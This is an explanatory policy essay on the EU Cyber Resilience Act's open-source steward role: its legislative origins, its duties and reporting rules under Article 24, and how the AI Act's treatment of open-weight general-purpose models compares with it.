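# The EU Cyber Resilience Act's open-source steward role as a model for governing open-weight AI

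## How the steward role arose, 2022–2023

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is a European Union regulation that sets security requirements for the hardware and software it calls "products with digital elements". EU product law already had roles for manufacturers, importers and distributors. The CRA added the open-source software steward, a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards have a few light duties, and the authorities cannot fine them. The role emerged late in the negotiations of 2022 and 2023, in which EU lawmakers and open-source organisations argued over who should be responsible for the security of software that its developers give away.

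### Open source, foundations, product law and open weights

Open-source software comes with its source code, the text that programmers write, and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it. A project may have a single volunteer or hundreds of contributors, many employed by companies that use the software. Manufacturers copy finished components into their own products, usually without paying and often without contacting the developers. Lasota's *The CRA and the Challenges of Regulating Cybersecurity in Open Environments* cites an estimate that up to 90% of the software developed today has open-source elements. NLnet Labs, a non-profit that writes software for the internet's naming and routing systems, estimated that one of its routing programs had 2,000 installations and that 1,400 networks used another. Fewer than ten of these users funded the development, Maarten Aertsen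 of NLnet Labs writes in *Open-source software vs. the proposed Cyber Resilience Act*.

Larger projects often belong to a foundation, such as the Eclipse Foundation or the Apache Software Foundation. The foundation hosts the code and development tools, holds the trademarks and sets the rules for accepting changes, so that competing companies can work on shared code. It does not normally sell the software.

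EU product law makes the manufacturer, meaning whoever places a product on the EU market under its own name, responsible for compliance. The manufacturer assesses the product's risks, writes technical documentation and affixes the CE marking to declare that the product meets EU requirements. For some riskier products, it must first hire an outside auditor. National market surveillance authorities check compliance. The system assumes that the manufacturer is a business that controls how the product is made and can recover the cost of compliance through its price.

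An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Other companies build these models into commercial products, as they do with open-source software, and the publisher has little control over what happens after release. In both fields, lawmakers therefore have to decide how to divide duties between the party that publishes the component for free and the party that earns money from the finished product.

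### The Commission's proposal of September 2022

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced the CRA in September 2021. The Commission, which drafts EU legislation, adopted its proposal on 15 September 2022, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). In recital 10, the Commission wrote that the CRA should not cover free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". Its examples of commercial activity were charging for software or technical support, running a platform that earns money from other services, and using personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability.

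The Commission's proposal did not define "commercial activity", so in November 2022 Aertsen turned to the Blue Guide, the EU's general handbook on product rules. Under the guide, a non-profit can carry out a commercial activity if it supplies goods in a business-related context. This is judged case by case, partly on how regular the supply is. In principle, only occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists are excluded. Aertsen pointed out that this exclusion was of little use to the software society most depends on, such as the BIND name server, a staple of internet infrastructure that had been shipping for 40 years. NLnet Labs earned part of its income from paid support, which was one of the Commission's examples of commercial activity.

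OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank on open technology, found further weaknesses in *The CRA and Open Source Software* (2023), a submission to the Commission that Eclipse, the Open Source Initiative and three business associations supported. It noted that the exemption appeared only in a recital, which explains the aims of an EU law, and not in the articles, which contain the binding rules. It also warned that one participant in a shared project might be liable for the work of collaborators over whom it had no authority, and that websites that only host code could count as distributors.

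Foundations had particular reason to worry because they look much like manufacturers. A foundation is a legal body with a name, trademarks and a record of regular releases, whereas an informal group of developers gives an authority nobody to address. Mike Milinkovich, the director of Eclipse, later wrote in the Eclipse Foundation's *Good News on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023) that every open-source project of any importance would have had to meet unrealistic requirements and affix the CE marking, with outside audits for critical infrastructure such as operating systems. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act*, even the larger foundations do not employ staff to check that code complies with regulations, and they would have had to build a new operating unit.

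Interested parties made these forecasts before anyone had applied the text, and the most dire ones depended on a broad reading of "commercial" that the Commission had not ruled out. Writing later, Lasota agrees with the critics that the proposal placed liability and compliance burdens on people who could not reasonably bear them.

### The open letter of April 2023

On 17 April 2023 a group of open-source organisations took the complaint to the Parliament and the Council, which would amend the proposal. The signatories of the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023) include the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe, The Document Foundation, Software Heritage, the Open Source Initiative, OpenForum Europe and OW2, as well as business associations from Portugal, France, Germany and Finland and their European umbrella body, APELL. The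 Eclipse Foundation's press release (2023) gives the number of signatories as twelve, but the printed list has thirteen lines, apparently because the Finnish centre COSS appears twice.

The signatories complained chiefly about procedure. They wrote that open-source software made up more than 70% of the software in digital products in Europe, and that the EU was about to regulate it without an in-depth consultation. They predicted a "chilling effect" on development, asked lawmakers to consult them and to allow for the variety of ways people build open-source software, and offered to send a delegation. They proposed no wording and no new legal role. Timing was part of the trouble. Aertsen (2024) conceded in *What I learned in Brussels* that the community had noticed the CRA only once the proposal was out, and that catching up was "like chasing a train that has already departed".

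### Two drafts in July 2023

The Cyber Resilience Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Both settled their negotiating positions in July 2023, but they differed on what counted as commercial activity.

The Council looked only at how software reached its users. Under its text, charging for support was commercial if the charge did more than recover costs, and so was supplying software intending to monetise it. How the software was developed or financed did not matter, so a foundation that depended on company contributions would not become a manufacturer for that reason alone.

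Nicola Danti, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the file, initially wanted to exempt developers who earn no money from a project and to have the Commission publish a manual on what counts as a business activity, according to a May explainer from the European Parliament (2023). The industry committee adopted a more complex version on 19 July. In its report, published a week later by the European Parliament (2023), the committee judged each product by both how it was developed and how it was supplied. It treated fully decentralised development, in which no single commercial entity controls what goes into the code, as a sign that a project was non-commercial. A project was generally commercial if a company's employees were the main contributors and could decide which changes to accept. Donations counted as a sign of commercial activity only if they came from companies and recurred.

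That last condition applied to the way many foundations and projects are funded. Mozilla (2023), the maker of the Firefox browser, objected that recurring company donations would bring a project under the Act even if it did no business. The Free Software Foundation Europe warned in *Cyber Resilience Act & Free Software* (2023) that some projects might have to stop completely, and noted that the Parliament's consumer protection committee had voted for stronger protection. The control test was also awkward because the companies that do the most for a component's security, by paying staff to maintain it, would be the most likely to turn it into a regulated product. DevClass reported that the committee nonetheless approved its draft by 61 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions. ITPro's *What's the EU's problem with open source?* discussed the vote alongside a campaign by GitHub, Hugging Face and others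 over open-source AI and the AI Act.

Neither draft mentions a steward in its recitals on open source. In September 2023, as the talks between the institutions were about to start, the Eclipse Foundation (2023) publicised a second open letter, whose signatories warned that the CRA could increase large corporations' control over open-source initiatives. The steward appears in the compromise that negotiators reached on 30 November, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on horizontal cybersecurity* (2023). The Dutch software developer Bert Hubert had written about the role before the deal, in berthub.eu's *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, after finding it in "newer versions" of the Act. Lawmakers therefore most likely added the role between late July and the end of November 2023.

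The steward role Hubert described was clumsier and more burdensome than the one in the final text. An organisation qualified only if it made open-source products available on the market and the software came from "collaborative development", which the drafters defined as development that no single person controls. Yet the steward was also supposed to govern and manage that software. Its duties included fixing vulnerabilities without delay, testing and reviewing the software's security, and reporting incidents within 24 hours to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The draft already ruled out financial penalties, though Hubert thought a steward's life "could nevertheless become quite miserable".

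### Other ways to solve the problem

A special role for foundations was one of several options. OpenForum Europe's January submission had listed four: lawmakers could make CRA compliance a voluntary seal of quality, exempt open-source software altogether, move the duties to someone other than manufacturers and distributors, or start with a few product categories and expand later. The argument for a full exemption was that published source code and a permissive licence already let anyone audit the software and release a repaired version.

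The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, had supported that submission but opposed exempting software simply because it is open source. It argued that such an exemption would open a loophole for "openwashing", in which a company makes false or inflated claims of openness to gain the advantages of the label. A manufacturer could publish its code, keep selling the product and escape the security rules. The case for exemption also has a gap, because the right to audit software does not mean that anyone does so. Lasota notes that flaws in widely used projects with few maintainers can go unnoticed.

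The Initiative wanted lawmakers to exclude every activity that comes before the commercial deployment of software, whoever carries it out, and to make only those who benefit commercially and directly from deployment responsible for the CE marking. This would treat development in public like development inside a company, which product law also doesn't regulate until there is a product to sell. It would also avoid having to decide which developers are commercial, which the Initiative considered hopeless because open-source businesses earn money in so many ways. The Free Software Foundation Europe similarly wanted those who profit significantly from deployment to bring the software into compliance. But neither proposal required anyone to look after a component at its source.

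Hubert wanted manufacturers to pay to fill that gap. The drafts already required them to exercise due diligence over third-party components, for instance by checking whether the components had known vulnerabilities and received regular updates. Hubert proposed extending this clause so that companies relying on open-source components would have to invest in their security, perhaps through industry coalitions that pay for audits and improvements. The companies earning revenue would then bear the cost, and no authority would have to decide when a loose group of volunteers was organised enough to regulate.

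Due diligence without a duty to invest would have achieved less. As Aertsen had observed a year earlier, a manufacturer can satisfy it by isolating a risky component within its own product, which protects the product without improving the component or helping its other users. But Hubert's plan would not cover software that no manufacturer builds into a product, such as the Thunderbird email client, though he thought such cases rare. It also left open how companies would split the cost of a component they all use.

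### The agreement of 30 November 2023

The Council and the Parliament were close to a deal shortly before their final meeting. Agence Europe's *Cyber Resilience Act, co-legislators seek balance between roles of ENISA and CSIRTs* reported that the remaining work was mainly on which bodies should handle incident reports, so the negotiators may have settled most of the open-source rules by then. They reached agreement on 30 November, and the member states' representatives confirmed the text on 20 December. The agreed text is much closer to the Council's draft than to the Parliament's on what counts as commercial activity.

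| | Council, July 2023 | Parliament committee, July 2023 | Agreement, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and financing of development | Irrelevant | Company control points to commercial activity | Irrelevant |
| Donations | No separate rule | Can be commercial if companies give them regularly | Can be commercial if they exceed costs; not if the recipient has no intention of making a profit |
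| Paid technical support | Can be commercial if it does more than recover costs | Same | Same |
| Code-hosting platforms | Distributors only if they supply software commercially | Most are not distributors | Distributors only if they supply software commercially |
| Steward in the recitals on open source | No | No | Yes |

*Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) observes that monetisation became the decisive test. If the manufacturer of an open-source product does not monetise it, supplying it is not a commercial activity. The same applies to a component that other companies build into their products, even if those companies help to pay for it. Development by a non-profit is also not commercial, provided all earnings after costs serve its non-profit aims. OpenForum Europe's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward* (2023) called the new wording a "crucial clarification",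 but warned that businesses that monetise open-source software still faced a challenge.

The final law kept parts of the rejected alternatives. The negotiators separated the development of software from its supply, which was the core of the Open Source Initiative's case. Manufacturers that fix a flaw in someone else's component must share the fix with its maintainer, a rule that Aertsen welcomed. The Commission may also set up voluntary security attestation programmes, through which developers, manufacturers or public bodies can pay to have open-source software assessed. The law omits Hubert's central demand, that manufacturers must invest in the components they use.

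The narrower definition of commercial activity solved the foundations' problem, but a great deal of software that matters for security would now be outside the Act until a manufacturer built it into a product. The negotiators gave this gap as their reason for the steward role in recital 10d, which notes that many open-source products are important for cybersecurity but are not made available on the market in the legal sense. Under the recital, the organisations that keep these products viable should therefore come under a "light-touch and tailor-made regulatory regime". The negotiators dropped the requirement of collaborative development and included in the role both foundations and certain companies that publish open-source software.

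Olle Johansson remembered the motive differently. In a mailing-list exchange with Elizabeth Mattijsen (2025), *Open Source Software Stewards and CRA Whitepaper*, he recalled that a foundation risked being taken for a manufacturer and that lawmakers invented stewards "to give the foundations a role". The two accounts are compatible, but they describe different benefits. Under the final wording, the monetisation test and the rule on non-profits would have kept most foundations from being manufacturers even without the steward role. The role gave them a recognised status of their own, which Milinkovich noted was the first of its kind in any regulation, but it also imposed duties that they would otherwise have escaped.

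The role gave lawmakers an organisation to contact about software that much of industry might be using, without the fines and audits that had caused the revolt. Danti said in ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act* that the Parliament had "addressed the concerns of the open source community" while keeping the law ambitious. The negotiators also limited the steward's role so that manufacturers could not use it to avoid responsibility. Because stewards do not have a manufacturer's obligations, they may not affix the CE marking, and a company that builds their software into its own product remains responsible for the whole product.

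## What the law asks of a steward, 2024–2026

The 2023 compromise became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which entered into force on 10 December 2024. Most of it applies only from 11 December 2027, so no steward has yet had to comply. The role's practical meaning has to be inferred from the regulation's text and the Commission's July 2026 guidance.

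### Who counts as a steward

Under Article 3(14), a steward must be a legal person other than a manufacturer. Its purpose must include providing systematic, sustained support for the development of specific products with digital elements. Those products must be free and open-source software intended for commercial activities, and the steward must ensure their viability.

Because a steward must be a legal person, individual maintainers and informal groups cannot be stewards, however important their software is. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?*, an FAQ from a German cooperative for open-source software in industry, lists the Eclipse Foundation, the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V. as very probable stewards. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) expects most of the open-source community to qualify under the steward framework, according to its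 *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the definition, unless it means that most projects will be supported by a steward.

A steward must be "other than a manufacturer," but the Act's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product and markets it under their own name free of charge, which describes many foundations. These foundations avoid a manufacturer's duties because those duties apply only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. OSADL reads the wording to mean that a steward cannot also be a manufacturer, whereas the Commission decides the question separately for each product. Under the Commission's guidance, as summarized by a law firm in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a company that sells one version of its software and gives away a nearly identical "community version" has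 a steward's duties for the free version. It remains the manufacturer of the version it sells. An individual who does the same has no duties for the free version.

Recital 19 gives examples of sustained support: hosting source code, running the platforms on which developers collaborate, governing a project and steering its development. Although hosting is on the list, a host that a project could easily replace hardly ensures the project's viability. The compliance vendor Sorena makes the same distinction in its *FAQ item index*, which says that a foundation can be the steward of some projects and merely host others. The recital is also a little looser than the article because it refers to organisations that play "a main role" in keeping a product viable. On that reading, a project with two or three large backers could have more than one steward.

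The software must also be open source, which under the guidance requires sharing the code with the public, not just with paying customers. Under recital 19, commercial intent includes cases where manufacturers build a component into their products and regularly contribute to its development or help pay for it. An organisation can therefore become a steward partly because of what other companies do, whatever its own plans.

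### The three duties in Article 24

A steward must put in place a cybersecurity policy and document it verifiably. The policy has to encourage the software's developers to build it securely, handle vulnerabilities effectively and report them voluntarily to the authorities. It must also cover how developers document and fix flaws, and promote the sharing of information about them within the open-source community. Because the law only requires the policy to "foster" these practices, a steward does not guarantee that the software is secure or that anyone will fix it by a given date. The draft that Hubert read in 2023 would have made stewards fix vulnerabilities without delay. The policy must take account of the steward's legal and organisational arrangements, so a foundation that cannot give orders to volunteers does not need a policy that assumes it can. The authorities judge how thorough a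 policy must be.

Stewards must also cooperate with market surveillance authorities, at their request, to reduce the risks that open-source software poses. If an authority gives reasons for requesting the policy documents, the steward must provide those documents in a language the authority can easily understand. A manufacturer that receives such a request, by contrast, must provide everything needed to prove that its product conforms.

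The third duty is reporting, for which Article 24(3) applies a narrower version of the manufacturers' rules in Article 14. Stewards must report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they are involved in developing the software. An "actively exploited vulnerability" is a flaw for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Stewards must report severe security incidents only where these affect the systems they provide for development, such as a code repository or a build server, and they must then also inform the affected users. Manufacturers must inform users about exploited vulnerabilities as well, but Article 24(3) does not require this of stewards.

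The Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 tied a steward's reporting duties to the kind of support it gives. According to Sorena's summary, purely non-technical support, such as legal or financial help, does not in itself oblige a steward to report anything. The Open Regulatory Compliance working group, which the Eclipse Foundation hosts, based the second version of its white paper on this draft. Rico's *Update to the Stewards white paper* lists three tiers: non-technical support, IT infrastructure and engineering. These tiers fit Article 24(3) well. A steward that provides infrastructure must report incidents on that infrastructure, one that does engineering must report exploited vulnerabilities, and one that does both must report both.

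The white paper predates the final guidance, but its main points still appear to hold. Orrick's account of the final version confirms the white paper's conclusion that one company can have different roles for different products. The regulation itself sets the limits on reporting, so guidance cannot change them. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2026, repeats that stewards report only to the extent of their involvement. The guidance is also not binding. The March draft, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), acknowledged that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

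### Enforcement without fines

National market surveillance authorities supervise stewards as well as manufacturers. Under Article 52(3), an authority that finds a breach of Article 24 must require the steward to take all appropriate corrective action, and the steward must do so. An authority might tell a foundation to write a missing part of its policy. The article contains no sanction for a steward that refuses. If a manufacturer fails to act, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall its product and fine the company.

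Article 64(10) exempts stewards from administrative fines for "any infringement" of the Act. As first published, it set aside only paragraphs 3 to 9 of the article, but the highest fines, including those for breaches of the reporting rules in Article 14, are in paragraph 2. A literal reader could have argued that a foundation risked a fine of up to €15 million for a late report. This was almost certainly a drafting error, because the same provision exempts small manufacturers that miss the 24-hour reporting deadline, and that exemption would have had nothing to apply to without paragraph 2. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) changed the wording to "paragraphs 2 to 9" on 2 July 2025.

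The stewards' exemption covers only fines. Article 64(1) requires member states to set penalties for infringements in general, and the exemption does not mention that paragraph. A government could perhaps set another kind of penalty for stewards, though the lawmakers' stated aim of a "light-touch" regime would be a reason against a severe one.

| | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the software | Must assess risks and meet the Act's essential requirements | Must have a policy that encourages secure development |
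| Vulnerabilities | Must handle them for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if shorter | Must encourage developers to handle them; no minimum period |
| Documents | Technical documentation and a declaration of conformity, kept for at least ten years | The security policy, supplied on reasoned request |
| Reporting exploited vulnerabilities | All that it becomes aware of in its products | Only to the extent that it is involved in development |
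| Reporting severe incidents | All that affect the security of its products | Only those that affect the development systems it provides |
| Start of reporting | 11 September 2026 | 11 December 2027 |
| CE marking | Required | Not permitted |
| Consequences of a breach | Corrective action, withdrawal or recall, and fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Corrective action, but no administrative fines |

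Stewards' reporting duties start on 11 December 2027, according to both ENISA and OpenSSF. The date has caused some confusion because Recital 126 gives 11 September 2026 for reporting on exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, without distinguishing between manufacturers and stewards. But the binding rule, in Article 71(2), brings forward only Article 14 and the chapter on the bodies that assess products. Stewards' reporting duties come only from Article 24(3), which starts with the rest of the Act.

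### An example: an exploited flaw in a library

Suppose a foundation in Berlin employs two engineers who help develop a compression library that several companies build into their routers. On Friday 3 March 2028, one of these companies writes to the foundation that attackers seem to be using a flaw in the library. The engineers study the company's logs over the weekend and confirm the attack at 9:00 on Monday.

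The deadlines run from the moment the foundation becomes aware of the exploitation. Under the Commission's guidance, that happens when an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an article on an unofficial guide to the Act. The clock therefore probably starts on Monday morning and not with Friday's email. The foundation should keep its own record of the time, because ENISA's reporting platform did not record it when it opened. The foundation must then act without undue delay, and at the latest as follows:

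- By 9:00 on Tuesday 7 March, it sends an early warning, naming the member states where it knows the library is available.
- By 9:00 on Thursday 9 March, it describes the library, the flaw and the attack in general terms, along with any measures that it has taken or that users can take.
- If a patch comes out on Friday 17 March, it sends a final report by 31 March, covering the flaw's severity and impact, the details of the patch and anything it knows about the attacker.

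ENISA applies the same reporting deadlines to stewards as to manufacturers. One could argue that stewards have no fixed deadline, because Article 24(3) refers to the duty to report in Article 14(1) but not to Article 14(2), which contains the deadlines. ENISA's reading is more natural, since Article 14(2) spells out how to make the report that Article 14(1) requires. No deadline applies to the patch. The 14 days for the final report begin only when a fix or workaround exists, and Article 24 does not require a steward to produce one.

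The foundation files the report on ENISA's platform and selects Germany's computer security incident response team, because the foundation makes its security decisions in Germany. ENISA normally receives the report at the same time, and the German team passes it to its counterparts in other affected countries. The foundation's representative needs only a personal EU login with multi-factor authentication, and can file up to 20 reports before the national team has to verify the representative's link to the foundation.

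An American foundation with no office in the EU would have more trouble finding the right national team. It must look first to the country of its authorised representative, then to that of its importer or distributor, and finally to the country with the most users. A steward will often have no representative, importer or distributor, since it does not place its software on the market, and many open-source projects do not know where their users are.

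The router company has to send its own report, because the flaw is in its product too. If the foundation had given the project only legal advice and a bank account, it would not have had to report anything under the approach in the March draft. If the attackers had instead broken into the foundation's build server and been able to insert malicious code into the library, the foundation would have had to report a severe incident. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines would be the same, but the final report would be due within a month of the 72-hour notification, and the foundation would also have to warn affected users.

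### Security attestations

One of the simplest due-diligence checks on a component is whether it carries the CE marking. Recital 19 bars stewards from affixing the marking, so a company using their software has to rely on the other checks in recital 34, such as running its own security tests. Hundreds of companies may repeat the same checks on the same library.

The voluntary attestation programmes in Article 25 offer a way to share that work. An attestation can cover all or some of the Act's security requirements. One company could pay for an assessment that all the others use, although each would have a reason to wait for another to pay. The article allows but does not require the Commission to set up these programmes, so stewards cannot count on one being ready when their obligations begin.

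### Duties without money, and the treatment of small firms

Andrew Nesbitt, a developer who builds tools for tracking open-source dependencies, objects that the role brings duties but no money. The Act's text supports him, since it does not require manufacturers or governments to pay a steward for writing policies and filing reports. Recital 19 also creates an awkward incentive, because regular financial help from manufacturers is a sign that software is intended for commercial use. The donations that keep a project running can therefore help bring its foundation under the Act.

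Stewards may face extra work before their own legal duties begin. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since September 2026, and OpenSSF points out that they may trace a flaw to an open-source component and ask its maintainers or steward for help. The manufacturer remains responsible for its report, but a small project could receive urgent questions from many companies at once.

Nesbitt's objection largely stands, but the best reply is that the duties add little burden for any organisation that already handles vulnerabilities properly, and that the Act gives stewards something in return. Manufacturers must share their fixes, which saves the project some labour. National authorities can also collect manufacturers' lists of software components to find out which open-source projects the EU depends on most. This would help public funders decide where to spend money, but would not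 oblige them to spend any. The EU Open Source Strategy of June 2026 includes plans for a stewardship toolkit, which could save small foundations from each drafting a policy from scratch, and for a study of an EU framework for foundations. Neither plan amounts to regular funding.

Amanda Brock, who leads the industry body OpenUK, complains instead that individuals and small firms that earn their living from services around open-source software fare worse than foundations. Under recital 15, paid support that does more than recover costs can count as commercial activity, so a developer who gives software away and lives on support contracts could become a manufacturer, with all the obligations in the table's first column. Recital 18 protects foundations through a rule for non-profits, which a developer who lives on that income cannot use.

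The July guidance answers much of this. According to Orrick, merely offering support, training or consultancy for separate purchase does not count as placing free software on the market. A small firm with that business model would then have at most a steward's duties, if it meets the other conditions, and an individual would have none. The guidance is more generous than recital 15 suggests on its face, and it would not bind a court. But firms that charge for the software itself, or for an enterprise edition, are manufacturers of what they sell, and the only fines the smallest of them escape are those for missing the 24-hour deadline.

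## Open models under the AI Act and calls for a lighter role, 2023–2026

In July 2023, while the Parliament and the Council were settling their positions on the Cyber Resilience Act, EU lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Open-source developers had a similar fear about both laws, that people who give their work away might have to meet rules suited to companies selling products. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, spares the publishers of some open models part of the paperwork, but it has no separate role for an organisation that supports a model it did not develop.

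### The coalition paper of July 2023

Six organisations published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* in late July 2023 to make the case for open-source AI. They were GitHub and Hugging Face, which run platforms where developers share code and models; EleutherAI and LAION, non-profit groups that train and release models; and Creative Commons and Open Future, which promote open licences and shared digital resources. GitHub wrote in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* that the Act might regulate open-source projects "as if they are commercial products or deployed AI systems".

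The coalition objected mainly to the Parliament's draft, which exempted open-source AI components from most rules but appeared to exclude "foundation models", the term then in use for large models that others adapt to many tasks. It thought volunteers could not meet several of the proposed duties. A quality management system needs staff who know the law and a planned final product. Researchers who borrow time on a computing cluster cannot accurately measure what the cluster consumes. An informal group may also have nobody to keep its documents for ten years. EleutherAI was a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

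The coalition made five requests. It wanted lawmakers to define "AI component" and to make clear that developing open-source components together, or sharing them in public repositories, does not bring developers under the Act. It supported creating an AI Office that would work with the open-source community, and asked that researchers be free to test systems in limited real-world conditions. It also wanted two levels of duties for foundation models. All foundation models would need risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and transparency. Heavier duties would apply only to models that companies deploy commercially or that pass a threshold, which the AI Office would set and review.

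One lesson the paper drew from the draft CRA was that a manufacturer using an open-source component had to make its product compliant but had no right to the developers' help. The paper did not mention stewards.

Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 and gave the coalition much of what it wanted. They created the AI Office within the Commission and stated in recital 103 that publishing a component in an open repository is not in itself monetisation. Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibitions or must meet its transparency rules, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The Act sets two levels of duties for foundation models, which lawmakers renamed general-purpose AI models. It even exempts many open models from the technical documentation requirement, which the coalition had accepted for all open models.

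The coalition lost on real-world testing, which the Act leaves outside its research exemption, and on the duty to help downstream companies. Under Article 25(4), anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk AI system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The article exempts open-source tools and other components, but not general-purpose models. Publishers of open weights seldom know who has downloaded them, and the article does not explain how they should make these agreements.

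### The duties of model providers

A model provider is any person or organisation that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This includes charities that give their models away. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Most hobbyists' models fall far below this threshold, so their developers have no duties under this part of the Act.

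Article 53(1) requires providers to write technical documentation for the authorities, give downstream providers the information they need to build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The copyright policy must include a way to detect and respect rights holders' objections to data mining (Springlex, *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

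A qualifying open model is exempt from both kinds of documentation and from having a representative, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. Lawmakers kept the requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary because, according to recital 104, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. inno3, a French consultancy, calls the result a "hybrid regime".

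| | Qualifying open model | Other general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is abroad | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |
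| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Same | Same |

The clearest difference from the steward role is that the Commission can fine the provider of a free model, for instance for failing to publish a summary of the model's training content, while stewards face no administrative fines. For a non-profit with little turnover, the maximum fine is €15 million, though the Commission must keep each fine proportionate.

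### Which open models qualify

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption, because it depends on the licence, what the provider publishes and how the provider earns money. The Commission's guidelines set out the details. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, it may require users to credit the developer or to keep the same licence for modified versions. It may also contain proportionate, non-discriminatory safeguards against high-risk uses. It cannot limit the model to research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution or require companies above a certain size to obtain separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require separate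 permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so models under those licences do not qualify.

The provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but does not have to publish the training data or code. inno3 objects that this minimal definition does not ensure that anyone could reproduce the model, and that it invites companies to present restricted models as open. The Commission's licence conditions address much of the concern about restricted models, but not the concern about reproducibility.

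The provider also must not monetise the model. Charging for access counts as monetisation, as does a dual licence that lets academics use the model for free but requires companies to pay. Recital 103 adds paid technical support and some uses of personal data, much as the Commission's 2022 proposal for the CRA did. But the AI Act lacks the final CRA's rule for non-profits, so a foundation that earns money from a model has to pass the same test as a company.

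### The systemic-risk threshold

The exemption ends when a model poses a "systemic risk". Article 51 of the Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which are fragments of text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations and fall below the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same data would need about 1.8 × 10^25 and exceed it.

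The provider of the larger model must notify the Commission and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Unless the provider's argument succeeds, an open model loses all its exemptions, and its provider must supply the documentation, test the model against attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering.

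Computing power is a rough measure of danger, and the number of models above the threshold is growing. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to one in April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Commission can change the figure by itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. A higher threshold would help publishers of open models more than their closed competitors, because open publishers would regain the exemption as well as losing the extra duties.

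### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

Model providers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also has a complaints channel for downstream providers who think a model provider has broken the rules, Gao (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

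Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the exemptions for open models, the compute threshold, the duties of model providers or the Commission's power to fine them. It made a smaller change to the codes of practice, voluntary documents that providers can follow to show compliance. The Commission can no longer make a code generally valid through an implementing act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

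Another amendment may affect open models indirectly. Lawmakers changed the Act so that breaches of Article 25(4), on written agreements with the providers of high-risk systems, can lead to a fine. The article will not apply before December 2027, but publishers of open general-purpose models now have more reason to worry about it.

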